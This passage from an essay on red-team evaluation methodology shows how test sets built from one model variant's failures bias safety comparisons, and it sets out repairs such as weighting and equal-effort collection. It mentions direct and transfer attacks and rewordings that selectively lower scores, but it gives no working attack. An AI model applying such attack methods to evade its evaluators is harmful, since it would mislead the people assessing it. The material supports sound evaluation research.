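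Using a panel of models to select prompts reduces the bias without eliminating it. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they repeated the selection with six of the models and scored the seventh on the resulting set. Mid-ranking models scored within 3 points of the average of the other six, so they concluded that there is almost no bias.

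That comparison doesn't account for how the models scored before selection. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.2% on the full set, and the published figures imply that the other six averaged 74.4%. (The six answered every dropped question correctly, so their full-set average can be calculated from their average on the kept questions.) On the questions selected using those six models, Llama scored 52.9% and the six averaged 54.7%, so selection reduced Llama's deficit from about 8 points to about 2. By the same calculation, the held-out model gained on the others in all six cases the paper reports, by 1.5 to 8 points.

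The order of the models hardly changed, however. Only two swapped places, and they were 0.8 points apart on the full set. A set selected with a panel is therefore reasonably fair to two variants if both were on the panel, or if neither was on it or closely related to a member. It is not fair if only one was on the panel.

Selecting prompts that a model failed also collects bad questions and mistaken verdicts. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed on the right answer 88.5% of the time across MNLI, but only 73.2% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model. In a red-team set, a mistaken verdict could be a harmless answer from A that the judge wrongly flagged. If the judge keeps making the same mistake about A's style, it will keep failing A but not B.

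People should therefore check the saved failures before anyone uses them in a comparison, preferably without knowing which model failed. In *M-GATE*, two linguists reviewed each sentence without seeing which models had failed on it, and rejected about 17%.

### Who tests which variant

So far the team had a fixed list of prompts. In practice, testers write prompts as they go, and what they write depends on their skill, what they have learned and how the model answers.

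Suppose experienced testers cause a failure in 12% of their attempts and beginners in 4%, whichever variant they test. If experienced testers make three quarters of the attempts on A and one quarter of those on B, the failure rates are 10% for A and 6% for B, even though the variants are equally safe. The assignment of testers confounds the comparison just as a router's assignment of prompts does. Assigning testers to variants at random removes this confounding on average, and having every tester work on both variants removes the effect of stable differences in skill exactly.

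If testers work on both variants and all start with A, they will be more practiced by the time they reach B, which makes B look worse. But they may also have learned habits that suit A and waste time on B. Starting a random half of the testers on B balances these effects if learning carries over about equally in both directions. Hiding the variant's name also helps, since a tester who expects the new version to be safer may give up on it sooner.

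Feedback and pay can focus this learning on particular models. The linguists who wrote sentences for *M-GATE* saw immediately which panel models each draft had fooled, and the project paid them only for sentences that qualified. This collects hard sentences efficiently, but it encourages writers to study the weaknesses of the five panel models. A red team that gets a bounty for every failure of A has the same incentive to study A's weaknesses.

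If a team tests A in March, publishes its prompts, and then tests B on them in September, B's developer may have trained B on those prompts in the meantime. If so, B's low failure rate on them doesn't show how it would handle new ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which testers develop using the model under test, from transfer attacks, which they develop using another model. Running A's saved failures on B compares direct attacks on A with transfer attacks on B. B may fail less often only because nobody has tried to adapt the attacks to it. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025) found that rewording questions without changing their meaning can lower one model's score while having little effect on others, which was enough to change rankings.

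When testers adapt to each answer, the two variants can't receive the same prompts, but an evaluator can still pair results by goal. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, published attack success rates usually count goals achieved rather than individual attacks. The evaluator can write a list of goals, randomly assign testers of similar skill to each variant for every goal, and give them the same time and number of attempts. Each goal then yields one difference between the variants. The result measures how well each variant holds up against someone who adapts to it, which is closer to the real threat than a replay of old prompts.

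### Repairing the set

The easiest fix is to save every prompt that testers tried, including those that didn't make A fail. In the example, running both variants on all 1,000 prompts, or on a random sample of them, gives 8% for each. The prompts are then no longer selected by how A answered, but A still influenced what testers chose to write, so even a full log of attempts on A can lean toward its weaknesses.

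Teams often have only the failures. The table shows what several other repairs do in the example when both variants give new answers.

| Prompts in the set | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's failures | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| B's failures | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Equal-effort collection from A and B | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Failures of a third model that somewhat resembles A | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
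| A's failures, weighted by inclusion probability | 40% | 40% | 0 |

**Equal effort against both variants.** The team makes 1,000 attempts on A and 1,000 similar attempts on B, and pools the failures. In the example, the two biases cancel because the variants are mirror images. In general, the measured gap in a pooled set is

**(average of a² − average of b²) / (average of a + average of b).**

With equal overall rates, this is zero only if the averages of a² and b² are also equal, meaning the variants' failures are equally concentrated. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, A always fails on 80, while B fails 10% of the time on 800 others. Each fails 8% of the time overall, so equal effort yields 80 failures from each. When the evaluator reruns these 160 prompts, A fails on all 80 of its own, a rate of 50%, but B fails again on only 8, a rate of 5%. The result is a false gap of 45 points,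 even though the evaluator collected failures from both variants equally.

Equal effort also has to mean the same number of attempts on each variant, not the same number of saved failures. Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 prompts, A fails 40% of the time on 200 prompts and B fails 40% of the time on 50 others, so their overall failure rates are 8% and 2%. A thousand attempts on each variant yield 80 failures from A and 20 from B. Rerunning both variants on those 100 saved prompts gives failure rates of 32% for A and 8% for B, which preserves the 4-to-1 ratio. If the team instead keeps searching until it has 80 failures from each, the rerun gives 20% for both.

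Quotas like this are common because they produce balanced sets. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) aimed to collect 50 questions per attribute, such as race, from each of several models. Some models showed bias so rarely that the search stopped after 20 rounds with fewer than 50 questions, and for race the project used another model to fill the gap. A team using a quota should at least record how many attempts each failure took, because those counts are direct evidence of which variant fails more often.

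Collecting failures from a third model, C, avoids targeting either variant, but it works only if C's failures resemble A's and B's equally. In the table, C fails on 50% of drug prompts and 30% of fraud prompts, which leaves half of the original bias. If C is an earlier version of A and fails exactly where A does, the whole bias remains. An unrelated model is safer than one related to either variant, and several unrelated models are safer than one. The evaluator can check C by running all three models on some ordinary prompts and comparing where they fail.

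**Weighting by inclusion probability.** Each drug prompt in the set of A's failures had a 0.6 chance of being included, and each fraud prompt had a 0.2 chance. With weights of 1/0.6 and 1/0.2, the 60 drug prompts count as 100, and so do the 20 fraud prompts. Both variants then have the same failure rate, 40%.

The 40% is an average over only the 200 prompts on which A can fail, because weighting cannot account for the prompts left out of the set. Suppose B also failed 30% of the time on 100 prompts about hacking, on which A never fails. B's overall failure rate would be 11%, but the weighted comparison would still show a tie.

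In practice nobody knows A's failure rate on each prompt, but the evaluator can estimate each saved prompt's weight by rerunning A on it until A fails again and counting the runs it takes. The count averages 1.67 for a prompt on which A fails 60% of the time and 5 for one on which A fails 20% of the time, which are exactly the weights needed. These runs must be separate from the ones that supply the scores, and the example would need about 200 of them. The weights are noisy, so a small set may give a very uncertain result, and the method can't be used if the developer has retired A.

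Combining this with equal-effort collection covers every prompt on which either variant can fail. The evaluator flips a coin before each rerun to choose the variant, stops at the first failure, and again uses the number of runs as the weight. In the example with concentrated failures, the estimates change from 50% and 5% to 9.1% for both variants, which is the correct rate for the 880 prompts on which one of them can fail.

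All these weights correct for the chance that a variant failed on a prompt someone tried. A prompt's inclusion probability also depends on the chance that someone would think of it, which no rerun can measure. Even a perfectly weighted result therefore applies only to the prompts this team tends to write.

### Does the gap depend on the source?

Whatever repair the evaluator chooses, each prompt's record should show which model's failure put it in the set, so that the evaluator can report the gap separately for each source. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests language models as judges, does this with its hard items. One group contains the 245 items on which at least one of the seven tested judges had made a mistake. The other contains 139 items built separately, to avoid testing judges on a set made from their own errors. The groups also differ in content, since the error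 to catch is a made-up fact in 62% of the first group's items and 28% of the second's.

Separate results also allow a test for selection bias. The evaluator computes the average paired difference on A's failures, does the same on B's failures, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

**z = (gap on A's failures − gap on B's failures) / √(SE² on A's failures + SE² on B's failures).**

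In the example, B leads by 20 points on A's failures and trails by 20 on its own, a change of 40 points. With 80 prompts from each source and one new answer per variant, each average has a standard error of about 8 points. The standard error of the change is about 11 points, so z is 3.5, and a change this large would rarely occur by chance. The formula assumes the two sets share no prompts. If the team tried the same list on both variants, some prompts will be in both sets, and the evaluator should drop them from the test or account for the overlap.

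If the gap is about the same for both sources, the choice of source matters little, at least between these two. If B leads on both but by different amounts, the evaluator can be more confident about the direction of the gap than its size. A lead for B on its own failures is especially persuasive because those prompts were chosen for making B fail, but it is not proof, since B could still have many rare failures that the set underrepresents. If the lead changes with the source, as in the example, each variant has its own weak spots, and which one does better overall depends on how often users ask about drugs and fraud.

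A non-significant change is weaker evidence, because the test would usually miss a 10-point bias. With 80 prompts per source, it has 80% power only for changes of about 32 points or more. Getting several new answers per prompt increases the power, as in any paired comparison.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *JMedEthicBench*, using Japanese medical-safety prompts written by models. They found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower (on a ten-point scale) on prompts from a Claude model than on other prompts. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference.

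An evaluator who inherited only A's failures needs a modest number of prompts from other sources to run the test. These could be failures of B, failures of an unrelated model, or prompts that someone wrote without testing them on any model.

### What a set of known failures can show

A set built from one variant's failures is suited to some questions. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism. One harmful answer is enough to show that a model can give it, however the tester found the prompt. For a developer deciding what to fix, a list of such prompts is more useful than an unbiased failure rate.

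The set can also show whether known failures persist. The evaluator in the example can report that B failed on 24 of 80 prompts that A had once failed, and that A failed again on 40. A single recurrence of a serious failure may be enough to block a release, without any comparison between the variants.

The same numbers do not show that B is safer than A. They also do not show that B fixed 56 of A's 80 failures, because A itself passed 40 of the 80 prompts on the rerun. B would fail about 80 of the full 1,000 prompts, but only 24 of those failures would be on prompts in this set, so a developer who approved B based on this set would miss the other 56.

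If the developer trained B on the saved failures, testing B on them shows only whether the training worked on those prompts. To find out whether the fix extends to similar prompts, the developer can split the failures at random before training, then train on one half and test on the other. This test still doesn't cover new kinds of failure.

Failure-built sets also appeal statistically because they contain more failures to compare. A random draw of 80 prompts from the example's list would produce about six failures from each variant, too few for a comparison. The set of A's failures produces 40 from one variant and 24 from the other. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports a similar advantage for hard test sets in general, finding that texts its search picked for difficulty separated and ranked models better than randomly chosen texts.

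More failures make the estimate more precise, but it can still measure the wrong quantity. For example, OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted 7 of 13 large changes in real misbehavior, while replays predicted 12. An evaluator can gain some precision and still largely measure the right quantity by sampling difficult subjects more heavily, with known probabilities, if they choose those subjects without looking at either variant's answers.

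Sets of known failures also go out of date quickly. The best of the seven models in Huang and colleagues' pool scored 74.6% on the questions they selected. Newer models passed that score within about six weeks, and 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard now exceed it, with the best at 91.6%. As failures become rare, a set becomes less able to separate good models and needs refreshing.

Refreshing the set with new failures from the model now in use gives the next candidate the same unfair advantage. Suppose the developer in the example replaces A with B, rebuilds the set from B's failures, and then considers going back to A. On the new set, B fails 50% of the time and A fails 30%. By rebuilding the set this way after each switch, the developer could keep alternating between the same two models and record a 20-point improvement every time.
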